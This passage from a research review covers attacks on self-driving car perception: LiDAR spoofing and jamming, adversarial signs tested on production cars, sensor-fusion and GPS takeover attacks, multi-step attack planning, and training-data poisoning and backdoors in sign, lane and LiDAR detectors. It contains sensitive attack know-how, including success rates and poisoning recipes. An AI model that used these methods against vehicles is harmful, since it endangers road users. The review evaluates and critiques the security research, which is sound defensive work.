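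| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: detected without attack | No fingerprinting: hidden by flooding | Fingerprinting: detected without attack | Fingerprinting: hidden by adaptive flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

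The evidence is strong for the sensor without fingerprinting. The attack nearly always hid the pedestrian until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the distance a car at 60 km/h needs to brake, not counting the driver's reaction. The result for the sensor with fingerprinting is weaker than it looks. A 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres is no evidence of an effect, because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack.

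In a separate test, the driving software Autoware controlled the vehicle. The vehicle drove into an inflatable car at 5 km/h when the attack removed that car's points from the LiDAR data, and it braked from 15 km/h to a stop when the attack injected a fake wall. It detected objects only with an older type of LiDAR, so the test does not show what would happen if the vehicle also used cameras.

Software could probably recognise a jamming attack that floods a lidar with random points, because they look unlike any real scene, but it would still be unable to detect a pedestrian the attack had hidden. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites evidence that existing countermeasures don't reliably prevent such losses, and describes a method that aims to recover the scene from the full record of light at the receiver instead of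 the finished points. Until such methods work in cars, slowing down may be the best response.

### Shaped objects, mirrors and tape

Attackers can mislead a LiDAR with physical objects instead of a laser. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes a specially shaped object that, when placed on a car's roof, hid the car from LiDAR detection 80% of the time. Gupta and Passerone cite 3D-printed polyhedrons that detectors misclassified as vehicles. Randomised timing and fingerprinting do not stop such attacks, because the echoes are reflections of the LiDAR's own pulses.

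A mirror deflects laser pulses, so the LiDAR may receive no echo from it, or may record a reflected object as if it stood behind the mirror. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, use mirrors as a cheap alternative to custom-made objects. A solid object blocks the laser and leaves a gap, or shadow, in the points behind it, and detectors may treat such a gap as a sign of an object. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, in *Invisible but Detected*, exploit this by creating a false shadow. Their experiments covered distances of 1 to 14 metres, and their proposed defence succeeded in every case they tested.

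Other attacks require touching the car. At the security conference VehicleSec 2026, researchers from Munich presented a perspective-shift attack, in which tape over a LiDAR or camera misleads the sensor. Judging by the name, the tape probably changes the direction from which light seems to come. A LiDAR assigns each echo to the direction in which it fired, so a bend of one degree would make a pedestrian 50 metres away appear about 87 cm from their true position. In the post *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) points out that both sensors are within reach on a parked car and that owners rarely check them for tape. The post gives no success rates, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous the attack is.

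### What fusion can and cannot do

Systems combine sensor data at different stages. In early fusion, they combine raw or lightly processed data, for example by adding visual information from the matching camera pixel to each LiDAR point. In middle fusion, a separate network extracts features from each sensor's data, and the system merges these features before detecting objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system compares the resulting lists of objects.

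The effect of redundancy is easiest to see in late fusion. Suppose attacks on a camera and a LiDAR each succeed 20% of the time, independently of each other. If the system accepts an object only when both sensors report it, an attacker must deceive both to create a phantom, which works 4% of the time. But deceiving either sensor is enough to hide a real object, so an attacker who tries both succeeds 36% of the time. If the system accepts an object that either sensor reports, these figures are reversed.

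Using two sensors therefore makes one of these attacks harder and the other easier. With three sensors and a majority vote, an attacker who targets all three succeeds at either attack about 10% of the time. Adding the third sensor helps much less if a single cause can affect several sensors.

Early and middle fusion usually have no such explicit rule. The network learns how much weight to give each sensor, and developers can't simply read from its parameters which sensor will determine the output when the sensors disagree.

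Combining sensors stops many simple attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that simple LiDAR injection succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect in cars with several sensors.

### Deceptions on which the sensors agree

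Hallyburton and colleagues also found an attack that works against camera-LiDAR fusion, called the frustum attack. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so a box around a car in the image corresponds to a frustum, a region of space shaped like a pyramid without its tip. LiDAR points anywhere in this region line up with the box. The attacker injects false points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. Because these points are consistent with the camera image, the system detects a car but places it at the wrong distance.

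The attack worked against eight perception algorithms, five of which combined camera and LiDAR. According to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*, the attack also got past three defences designed to detect false LiDAR points. In a simulator, it misled the tracking and control of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu.

The attack is much harder to carry out on newer LiDARs because it requires false points in the shape of a car's surface. In 2023 measurements, Sato and colleagues found that attackers could draw a chosen shape only on the older VLP-16. The weakness in the fusion algorithms remains, however, and an attacker might still exploit it with a mirror or another object that returns echoes from the right direction.

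In 2021, Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an object designed to go undetected by both camera and LiDAR, with a shape that affected both the image and the laser echoes. Comparing the two sensors can't reveal such an attack because neither detects the object, and randomised timing doesn't help either. Accuracy is difficult for the attacker, however. Zhang and colleagues note that objects optimised under ideal conditions often don't match what sensors record on the road.

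In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) propose creating a phantom in both sensors at once, using infrared light for the camera and false signals for the LiDAR. They simulated the result by inserting matching images and LiDAR points into 400 recorded scenes. The detector accepted 88% of the phantom cars and 83% of the phantom pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

This experiment tests fusion less directly than the paper suggests. Khan and Hasan copied the signals for their phantoms from recordings of real objects, so the phantoms were cleaner than any an attacker has produced on a newer LiDAR. The paper gives no success rate for the same phantoms in the LiDAR data alone, so it is unclear how much the matching image mattered. On a real road, both false signals would have to reach the moving car within about a tenth of a second of each other and stay aligned.

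### When one sensor overrides the others

A system that combines position estimates usually gives more weight to the more certain ones. In the simplest case, with a satellite estimate whose typical error is *σ*ₛ and a LiDAR estimate whose typical error is *σ*ₗ, the satellite estimate gets the weight

*σ*ₗ² / (*σ*ₗ² + *σ*ₛ²)

If the LiDAR estimate is accurate to 10 cm and the satellite estimate to 1 metre, the satellite estimate gets about 1% of the weight, and a false signal that shifts it by 3 metres moves the combined position by only 3 cm. On a stretch of road with few landmarks, the LiDAR's error might grow to 2 metres. The satellite estimate then gets 80% of the weight, and the same false signal moves the combined position by 2.4 metres, enough to put the car in the wrong lane.

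Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, called such an override the take-over effect. Their attack on satellite positioning waited until the false signal could dominate the other sensors, then took advantage. On six recorded drives, it succeeded at least 97% of the time when the aim was to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% when the aim was to put it on the wrong side. This refuted the common belief that fusion alone defeats false satellite signals. However, the attack requires an uninterrupted false signal, which Zhang and colleagues consider hard to maintain.

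Attackers can also corrupt a position estimate based on LiDAR. Software computes this estimate by aligning each new scan with earlier scans or a map, and false points can distort the alignment. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated this on vehicles that located themselves with LiDAR alone. Such attacks often failed in cities and inside buildings, where distinctive surfaces keep the alignment stable. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limitation by changing the false points over time.

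Nagata and colleagues also found a defence that uses sensors already in the car. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation from inside the vehicle, where an outside laser can't affect them. If the LiDAR data indicates a movement that the inertial sensors didn't detect, the system can reject it. This check detected the attacks and reduced the resulting position error. Sound at the right pitch can also falsify inertial readings, but Zhang and colleagues report that this requires close range and precise alignment. An attacker would have to do this during the laser attack, which would be considerably harder than using the laser alone.

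By contrast, a second LiDAR adds little. Sato and colleagues note that LiDARs on the same car tend to cover separate areas to avoid interference, and that an attacker could aim a second device at the other one. They also argue that fusion with cameras and radar is far from sufficient because driverless cars rely so heavily on LiDAR. Their test with Autoware can't establish this, since it used LiDAR alone. *What Would Trojans Do?* also treats LiDAR as the critical sensor, and proposes a monitor that looks for disagreement between sensors. The monitor can work only if the attack leaves at least one sensor with different data.

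Each added type of sensor also brings its own weaknesses. Thermal cameras detect people in darkness and fog, but heise online's *Study* describes research from 2026 that found three previously unknown flaws in how these cameras process images. Heat sources near the road can trigger these flaws. Testing is therefore needed to show whether an extra sensor helps on balance, but researchers have done little of it. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion.

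## When does a fooled model become a fooled vehicle?

An attack succeeds at the model level if the model's output is wrong, and at the system level if the vehicle does something wrong or displays something false. A wrong output does not always lead to a wrong action, because the camera records an approaching object many times and other software decides what to do with each detection.

Whether an attack on the model affects the vehicle can depend on timing alone. Suppose a car at 50 km/h needs 24 metres to stop. If stickers hide a stop sign while the car is between 60 and 30 metres away, the car detects the sign late but can still stop at the line, so the attack fails even though the model was wrong for half the distance. Hiding the sign between 30 and 10 metres fools the model over a shorter distance, but a car that reacts only to what it currently detects would then brake too late to stop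 at the line.

### Early demonstrations on production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, targeted the sign reader of a production car without knowing anything about its model. They computed altered speed limit signs on their own classifiers and showed about 1,500 of them on a television screen to a camera at various distances and angles. About 100 of them misled a separate classifier from more than 90% of the positions where it read the normal sign correctly. The group chose a small set of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up around a test track in the Negev desert.

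A car then drove laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs succeeded, and they did so in almost every lap. In one unexpected reaction, the sign reader froze for about a minute, which the researchers counted as a success. The printed signs had already passed a demanding selection, so the 40% rate is a poor guide to how an arbitrary adversarial sign would perform.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports that stickers on the road made Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, misjudge the lane and steer into the one for oncoming traffic. Morgulis and colleagues noted the same year that the lab had not yet shown this in real driving conditions. Tesla said the attack was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. This argument relies on the driver to correct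 the error, so it does not apply to a car with nobody at the wheel.

The attack in McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) made a car speed up. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the security company's staff put black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The car read the limit as 85 mph, and its cruise control accelerated. Mind Matters' *McAfee* (2020) adds that the tape lengthened the middle of the 3 by two inches and that the test took place on a track. The cars, a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, used a Mobileye camera system that Tesla no longer installed by 2020. ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape* noted that the tape reportedly had no effect on newer versions.

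Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a Ben-Gurion University demonstration in which a drone projected a false speed limit sign onto a building beside a narrow street. The Mobileye unit in a passing Renault Captur then raised the displayed limit from 30 to 90 km/h, but the car did not accelerate because the unit only informs the driver.

Each team tested one car or one family of camera systems, so the results could not show how many cars on the market had the same weakness.

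### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large test across several production cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. By agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four, but they name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Of the tested cars, labelled C1 to C4, C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gives five pairings of car and sign.

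Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred to other models in physical tests: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues, 2018), SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). None of these three teams had released its code, so the group rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the teams. Under the original conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as reported, and the rebuilt SIB did better, at 84.5% compared with the reported 60.5%.

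For each attack, the researchers computed stickers on two surrogate models: YOLOv5, which locates and labels objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them. Five pairings, three attacks and two surrogates make 30 combinations.

All tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph (8 km/h), three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars displayed the signs in every run.

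Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the others failed in all three. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations tested on cars | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10 | 1 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10 | 1 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 10 | 0 |
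| All three | 51.6% (average) | 30 | 2 (6.67%) |

Both successes were against C2's recognition of stop signs. One used RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, and the other used SIB with YOLOv5. Both attacks were far more reliable on this car than their papers would suggest, so the low average understates the risk to C2 drivers. An attacker could buy or rent a C2, try patterns until one works, and then probably use that pattern against other cars of the same model. FTE had the best previous record of the three attacks, including a success against an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars here.

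Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three in about one test out of twenty. But none of the 84 runs of the 28 failed combinations succeeded, so it is unlikely that many of them had such a high success rate. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests already took more than two hours per car, and that the daylight would have changed too much during many more runs for a fair comparison.

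The low speed probably made the attacks harder. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so at the lower speed its camera records seven times as many images of the sign, any of which might lead to a correct detection. Attacks that failed on the roof might succeed more often at road speed, although motion blur could also weaken them.

The study covers three hiding attacks from 2018 to 2022. Its tests on the cars did not include attacks that create false signs or turn one sign into another, and it measured what the cars displayed, not whether they braked. Its success rate is not comparable with the 40% that Morgulis and colleagues found, because they counted a car that displayed nothing as a failed attack, whereas this was the goal for Wang and colleagues.

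Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in US cars in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all cars sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

### Spatial memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the group tested what the cars do after detecting a sign. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. They displayed a speed limit when they passed the spot, and C2 kept displaying a stop sign until it reached the spot. C1 had lost the sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait.

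These three cars store the sign together with its location and delete it only after passing that location, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps an object for three seconds at most. The design suits ordinary driving because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards, and a lorry may block the view of a sign that the car has already detected.

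Spatial memory makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign, because the car stores the sign after a single correct detection, so the attacker must prevent detection at every moment of the approach. It also makes it easier to create a false sign, because one false detection is enough.

Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign, and an attack has an independent 80% probability of succeeding at each. An attack that hides a real sign must succeed all five times, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. An attack that makes a false sign appear must succeed at least once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. Both attacks have a per-frame score of 80%. To work on 90% of approaches, the hiding attack would need a success rate of about 98% at each chance, while the false-sign attack would need only 37%.

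Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two formulas that researchers can use without a car. They divide the approach into *n* stretches and measure the attack's per-frame success rate *f*ᵢ in each one. The estimated success rates for the whole system are then

hiding: Π *f*ᵢ^(*m*/*n*)

appearing: 1 − Π (1 − *f*ᵢ)^(*m*/*n*)

where *m* = *d*/(*v* · *t*) is the number of chances to store the sign. Here *d* is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to store a detection. A car that detects signs from 30 metres, drives at 15 metres per second and needs 0.4 seconds has five chances. At higher speeds it has fewer, which makes hiding easier.

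The group applied the hiding formula to printed stop signs outdoors, using ordinary research models instead of cars. They averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Hiding attack | Known model: per frame | Known model: system estimate | Transfer to six models: per frame | Transfer to six models: system estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
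| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's average success rate can mislead because the attack's success varies with distance. Against a known model, it hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with spatial memory would have stored the sign. RP2 and FTE have higher system estimates after transfer than against the known model, possibly because the transfer figures are averages over six models and a few very vulnerable models can raise them.

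The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between attacks. In Zhao and colleagues' paper on SIB, the hiding attack against a known model was about three times as successful per frame as the appearing attack. But the system estimate was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing, and after transfer it was 12.4% and 64.2%. For another appearing attack, a refinement raised average per-frame success by 22% but raised the system estimate only from 98.2% to 100%.

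The formulas probably exaggerate the difference in success rates between hiding and appearing, because they treat the moments of an approach as independent. A sticker that works on one image often works on the next. If all five moments in the example always had the same outcome, hiding and appearing would both succeed 80% of the time. The true difference probably lies between zero and the formulas' estimate.

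Spatial memory also cannot fully explain the failures on the four cars. All six combinations failed on C1, which has no such memory, and both successes were against C2, which has it. The attacks may have transferred poorly to most of the cars' models. Wang and colleagues call spatial memory only one potential major factor.

They did not test appearing attacks on their cars, so the prediction that these attacks are easier is based on the memory experiment and the formulas. The prediction is consistent with the success of Ma and colleagues' false signs on two production brands, but that attack was newer and of a different type, so memory may not be why it worked.

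### Planning an attack in several steps

To hide a sign, an attacker must keep causing the same kind of error until the car has passed. Other goals, such as stopping a car in a traffic lane, may require a sequence of different errors. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) describes how an attacker could plan such a sequence.

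They represent the car as a finite state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The six states in their example are stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. In each state the car uses particular models, such as a curb detector for parking or a lane detector on a motorway, and the models' outputs determine its next action.

The attacker knows this state machine but has only limited knowledge of the models. For each state *s* and action *a*, the attacker has an estimate *α* of the probability of forcing that action. If the attempt fails, the car does what it would have done anyway. The probability that it moves from state *s* to state *s*′ is therefore

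*α* · *I* + (1 − *α*) · *P*(*s*′ | *s*)

where *I* is 1 if the forced action leads to *s*′ and 0 if it does not, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*) is the probability that the car would move there without an attack. For example, if an attacker can force a car to slow down with a probability of 0.5, and the car would slow down by itself with a probability of 0.2, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

With these probabilities, the attack becomes a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choices under uncertainty. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The attacker receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 elsewhere. A discount factor below 1 reduces later rewards, which favors faster attacks. Existing algorithms can compute the best policy, meaning the action to attempt in each state.

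A small example with invented numbers shows why the attacker has to plan ahead. In it, a car is keeping its lane, the attacker wants it to stop, and any failed step ends the attack.

| Route | First step | Second step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping → decelerating → stopped | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Lane keeping → parking → stopped | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

An attacker who chose the easiest first step would go through parking and have about half the chance of success of the route through decelerating. Decelerating is still the better route if the attacker can repeat failed steps and the car waits in its current state. It then takes 3.25 attempts on average (2 for the first step and 1.25 for the second), compared with about 4.8 through parking.

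A model that the car does not use in its current state can therefore determine the best attack on that state. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the car uses engine data when decelerating and GPS data when parking. The security of these two sources affects what the attacker should do during lane keeping, even if lane keeping uses neither. An engineer who tested each model separately could miss this.

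The car's driving style also affects what an attacker has to fake. A single false obstacle may be enough to stop a car that usually slows down for obstacles, but if the car usually drives around them, the attacker has to fake something larger, such as a blockage across several lanes.

Choi and colleagues present this as work in progress. Their mathematical model has not been tested on the road, and the user enters assumed success probabilities. Real values would be hard to obtain, as illustrated by the gap between the published success rates and those on the four production cars. The model also uses a fixed probability for each state and action, although success depends on the particular image. In the model, a failed attempt has no effect, but a real one might trigger a third action that neither the attacker nor the car's designers intended. A pure end-to-end driving network may also have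 no explicit state machine for the attacker to study.

The same framework could help defenders. Choi and colleagues ask whether changing the state machine, in addition to strengthening the models, could make a car more robust, but they leave this to future research.

### Documented chains from error to failure

Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for studies that traced an attack on a learned model through to the vehicle's behaviour. Their search covered January 2017 to January 2024 and returned 9,748 papers, of which they kept 21. The table lists some of the failure chains in these studies.

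| Manipulation | Model's error | Vehicle's behaviour | System attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the road surface | Detects a false lane line | Follows it into oncoming traffic | Tesla Model S |
| Projected signs or people | Accepts them as real | Brakes, slows down or follows a false lane | Tesla Model X; Renault Captur with a warning unit |
| Printed patch on a flying drone | Mistakes the patch for a person | Follows the patch instead of the person | Small drone |
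| Laser aimed at the camera | Misreads the colour of a traffic light | Runs a red light or makes an emergency stop | Simulator |
| 3D-printed traffic cone | Fails to detect it | Drives into it | Simulator |
| Patch on the back of a lorry | Misses the lorry or places it too far away | Accelerates and hits it | Simulator |
| Patch on a roadside billboard | Predicts the wrong steering angle | Leaves the road | Simulator |
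| False detections that slow down tracking | Loses track of a real object | Hits another car | Simulator |

Only two of the 21 studies attacked production cars, and two others used real drones. The remaining 17 attacked simulated vehicles or driving software. Simulators are cheap and safe, but they also let researchers arrange the scene exactly as an attack requires. The 95% crash rate reported for the attack on tracking, for example, may not hold on a real road.

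Thirteen studies targeted perception, seven targeted end-to-end models and one targeted planning. None attacked learned models for localisation or low-level control. The attacker had full knowledge of the model in most studies, but not in either of the two studies with production cars.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish targeted from untargeted chains. In a targeted chain, the attacker chooses a model error that should produce a particular failure, such as a reversed steering angle that takes the car out of its lane. In an untargeted chain, the attacker causes any error and observes what the vehicle does. Targeted chains are more effective but require more knowledge of the system.

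That knowledge includes how the vehicle moves. In one of the 21 studies, Ningfei Wang's group found in 2023 that earlier attacks on object detection often had no effect on a whole driving system because they didn't account for properties such as braking limits and the camera's position. Accounting for these raised the success rate by about 70%.

The taxonomy can't show how often a model error leads to a vehicle failure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded studies that attacked a vehicle but reported no system-level failure, so every study they kept reports such a failure. They also found little research into why some attacks fool the model without making the vehicle fail.

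### Malicious use on public roads

Researchers carried out all of these attacks as experiments. The studies of production cars and the taxonomy report no malicious attack of this kind on a public road, and therefore no harm to road users. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because none of these works was designed to find one.

Manufacturers may know more, but their public statements are limited. In its 2019 reply to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla wrote that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in the lab's report. That reply covers only one company and one set of attacks, up to 2019. Similarly, in a 2020 passage quoted by Mind Matters, McAfee described its work as a rare case in which researchers were ahead of adversaries.

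A real attack could also go unrecognised. The attacker could remove a sticker before anyone examined the scene, and a projected image would leave no trace there. The car's records might show only that it failed to detect a stop sign, which also happens without an attacker.

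## What can an attacker plant through the training data?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters samples that the model will learn from, whereas stickers, lasers and false signs target a model that is already trained. The attacker needs no access to any car, because the developers install the faulty weights in every vehicle.

### Choosing the samples

An attacker can usually change only a small part of the training data. Let *D* be the clean data and *P* the poisoned samples, of which there may be at most *k*. Training on both produces the weights

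*w*\*(*P*) = the *w* that minimises Σ *L*( *f*(*x*; *w*), *y* )

where the sum runs over all the samples in *D* and *P*. The attacker looks for the set *P* that

maximises *A*( *w*\*(*P*) ), with |*P*| ≤ *k*

where *A* measures how well the trained model does what the attacker wants. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation contains another. An exact solution is impractical, because the attacker would have to train a new network to score each candidate set. Attackers instead test their samples on a surrogate model or follow a recipe that has worked before.

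The goal *A* also determines how easily developers will notice the attack. An ordinary accuracy test will reveal an attack meant to make the model fail everywhere, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. A targeted attack makes the model fail on one input, such as the stop sign at a certain junction, and a test set is unlikely to contain that sign. An attack on a subgroup might affect only signs at night. If these make up 2% of the test images and accuracy on them falls from 95% to 45%, overall accuracy drops by one percentage point. A backdoor leaves the model accurate on all normal inputs and makes it fail only when the attacker's trigger is present.

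### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration of a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs and copied some of them. Near the bottom of each copied stop sign, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a sticky note, and they changed the label from "stop sign" to "speed limit". They then trained a standard detector on the original and altered images together.

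The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs. The rate was 94.2% when the trigger was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. Gu and colleagues also put a real sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. They do not report what share of the traffic sign images they poisoned, but in a similar experiment with handwritten digits, poisoning 10% of the images was enough for the attack to work.

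Training readily picks up such a rule because using it lowers the loss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stop-sign images carry the square and the false label. A network that ignores the square and always gives "stop sign" a score of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on each of the 950 clean images and about 4.6 on each of the other 50, for a total of about 240. A network that has learned to use the square can reduce the total to about 10. No clean image contradicts the rule, so gradient descent finds it while working as the developers intended.

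On clean images, the detector with the yellow-square backdoor had an average accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained one. A buyer who checked only this average would have accepted the detector. The version with the bomb was easier to detect, because a check of each class would have shown that its accuracy on clean speed limit signs was 76.3% instead of 88.3%.

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose any sticker and train the model to respond to it. This allows more freedom than evasion, where the weights of an honestly trained model determine which stickers will mislead it. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim had outsourced the whole training process, which gave the attacker in this experiment the unusual power to change the training settings as well as the data.

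### Poison with correct labels

A reviewer who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will see the mistake. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. In the traffic-sign example, the attacker would put the yellow square on real speed limit signs in the training data. The network might learn that the square indicates a speed limit, and the attacker could later stick one on a stop sign to make the network misread it.

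A network can recognise a speed limit sign without the square, so its loss on the poisoned images is already low and training does little to make it associate the square with the class. The attacker therefore has to design a trigger that resembles the features the network already uses for that class.

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) poisoned the training data of LiDAR detectors. They shaped a dense ball of extra points until a surrogate model detected a car wherever the ball appeared. They then added the ball to a correctly labelled car in 16 of the 3,260 training scans (0.5%) and trained a different detector on the result. When they placed the ball on pedestrians and cyclists in new scans, the detector reported cars in place of 73% of them. A ball of randomly placed points, used the same way in training and testing, had the same effect on 42%.

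The comparison shows that shaping the ball helped, but not how much of the effect came from the poisoning, because Parsons and Li do not report how an unpoisoned detector reacts to the same ball. A thick cluster of points around a pedestrian could confuse any detector, and even the random ball made every pedestrian and cyclist go undetected, so part of the 73% may be ordinary evasion. On a second detector, with 10% of the scans poisoned, the random ball worked better than the shaped one unless the researchers counted only confident detections. They also inserted all the points digitally, so nobody has yet shown that a physical object would have the same effect.

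*BadDreamer* (2026) applies a related idea to a world model, a network that predicts how a driving video will continue. The attacker inserts an oncoming rider into the first four frames of a training clip and leaves the next four, which the model learns to predict, unchanged. These clips are meant to teach the model that such a rider vanishes. A reviewer who inspected only the unchanged frames would find nothing wrong.

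### How outside data reach a driving model

Few developers produce all their data and models themselves. Each outside source gives an attacker different powers.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | A place to publish an altered copy, or control of the server that hosts the original | Recordings and labels |
| Labelling contractor | A job there or a stolen account | Usually only labels |
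| Recordings from customers' or survey cars | An object on a road where the cars will pass | The scene, but not the labels |
| Federated learning | Control of one or more participating cars | Local recordings, labels and the update sent to the manufacturer |
| Pretrained model | A place to publish a model, or control of the download | The whole model |

The simplest way to plant false labels is through a public dataset, since one altered copy can reach many developers. A labeller who cannot edit images has to use a trigger that already occurs in them, such as a common sticker. Parsons and Li consider false-label attacks unrealistic against carmakers that label their own recordings, because these companies control the process tightly and reviewers look for such errors.

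Someone who places an object at the roadside avoids this control but has to rely on clean-label poisoning. They also cannot choose which recordings the manufacturer uses for training. A fleet may record many hours of uneventful driving, and the manufacturer may discard the scene with the planted object. The 16 scans in *Mirage* did not have to pass any such selection, and they came from the same set used to design the trigger.

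In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the changes in the weights to the manufacturer, which averages them. This protects customers' privacy but prevents the manufacturer from inspecting the data. Gu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment on a related form of collaborative training, in which Shen, Tople and Saxena poisoned 10% of the data and made the model misclassify a chosen class with a 99% success rate. The attack had no trigger, so a normal accuracy test would probably have exposed it.

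A backdoor in a pretrained model can survive retraining for a task the attacker never saw. Gu and colleagues took a US sign detector that contained a backdoor and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a model built from a detector without a backdoor. With the trigger on the signs, the new model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model, so the backdoor had survived in a much weaker form.

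### Lanes, LiDAR and language

Recent experiments have used triggers that look more natural than a yellow square. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add traffic cones or patches of mud to 10% of the training images, placing them where lane detectors are most sensitive. They changed the labels so that the lanes disappeared, shifted sideways or turned by a few degrees. Across four detectors, the attack succeeded 67–76% of the time on a dataset of mostly urban roads and 81–95% of the time on a motorway dataset. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

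The researchers then photographed real cones on closed roads, by day and by night. The attack worked in 57 of 100 photographs, even though the detector had not been trained on images of these roads. However, the attacker in this study knew the original training data and the type of detector the victim would use.

LiDAR triggers have also worked outside simulation. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) simulated how a reflective plate on a car's rear window would appear in LiDAR data, added it to 15% of the training scans and shrank the labelled boxes around the cars. They disguised the real plate as a "Baby on Board" sign and made about 500 recordings with a LiDAR and a camera. The attack's success rate was 90–94% against three LiDAR detectors. Two earlier attacks, which did not model how the material reflects light, achieved 34–50% with a sign of the same shape.

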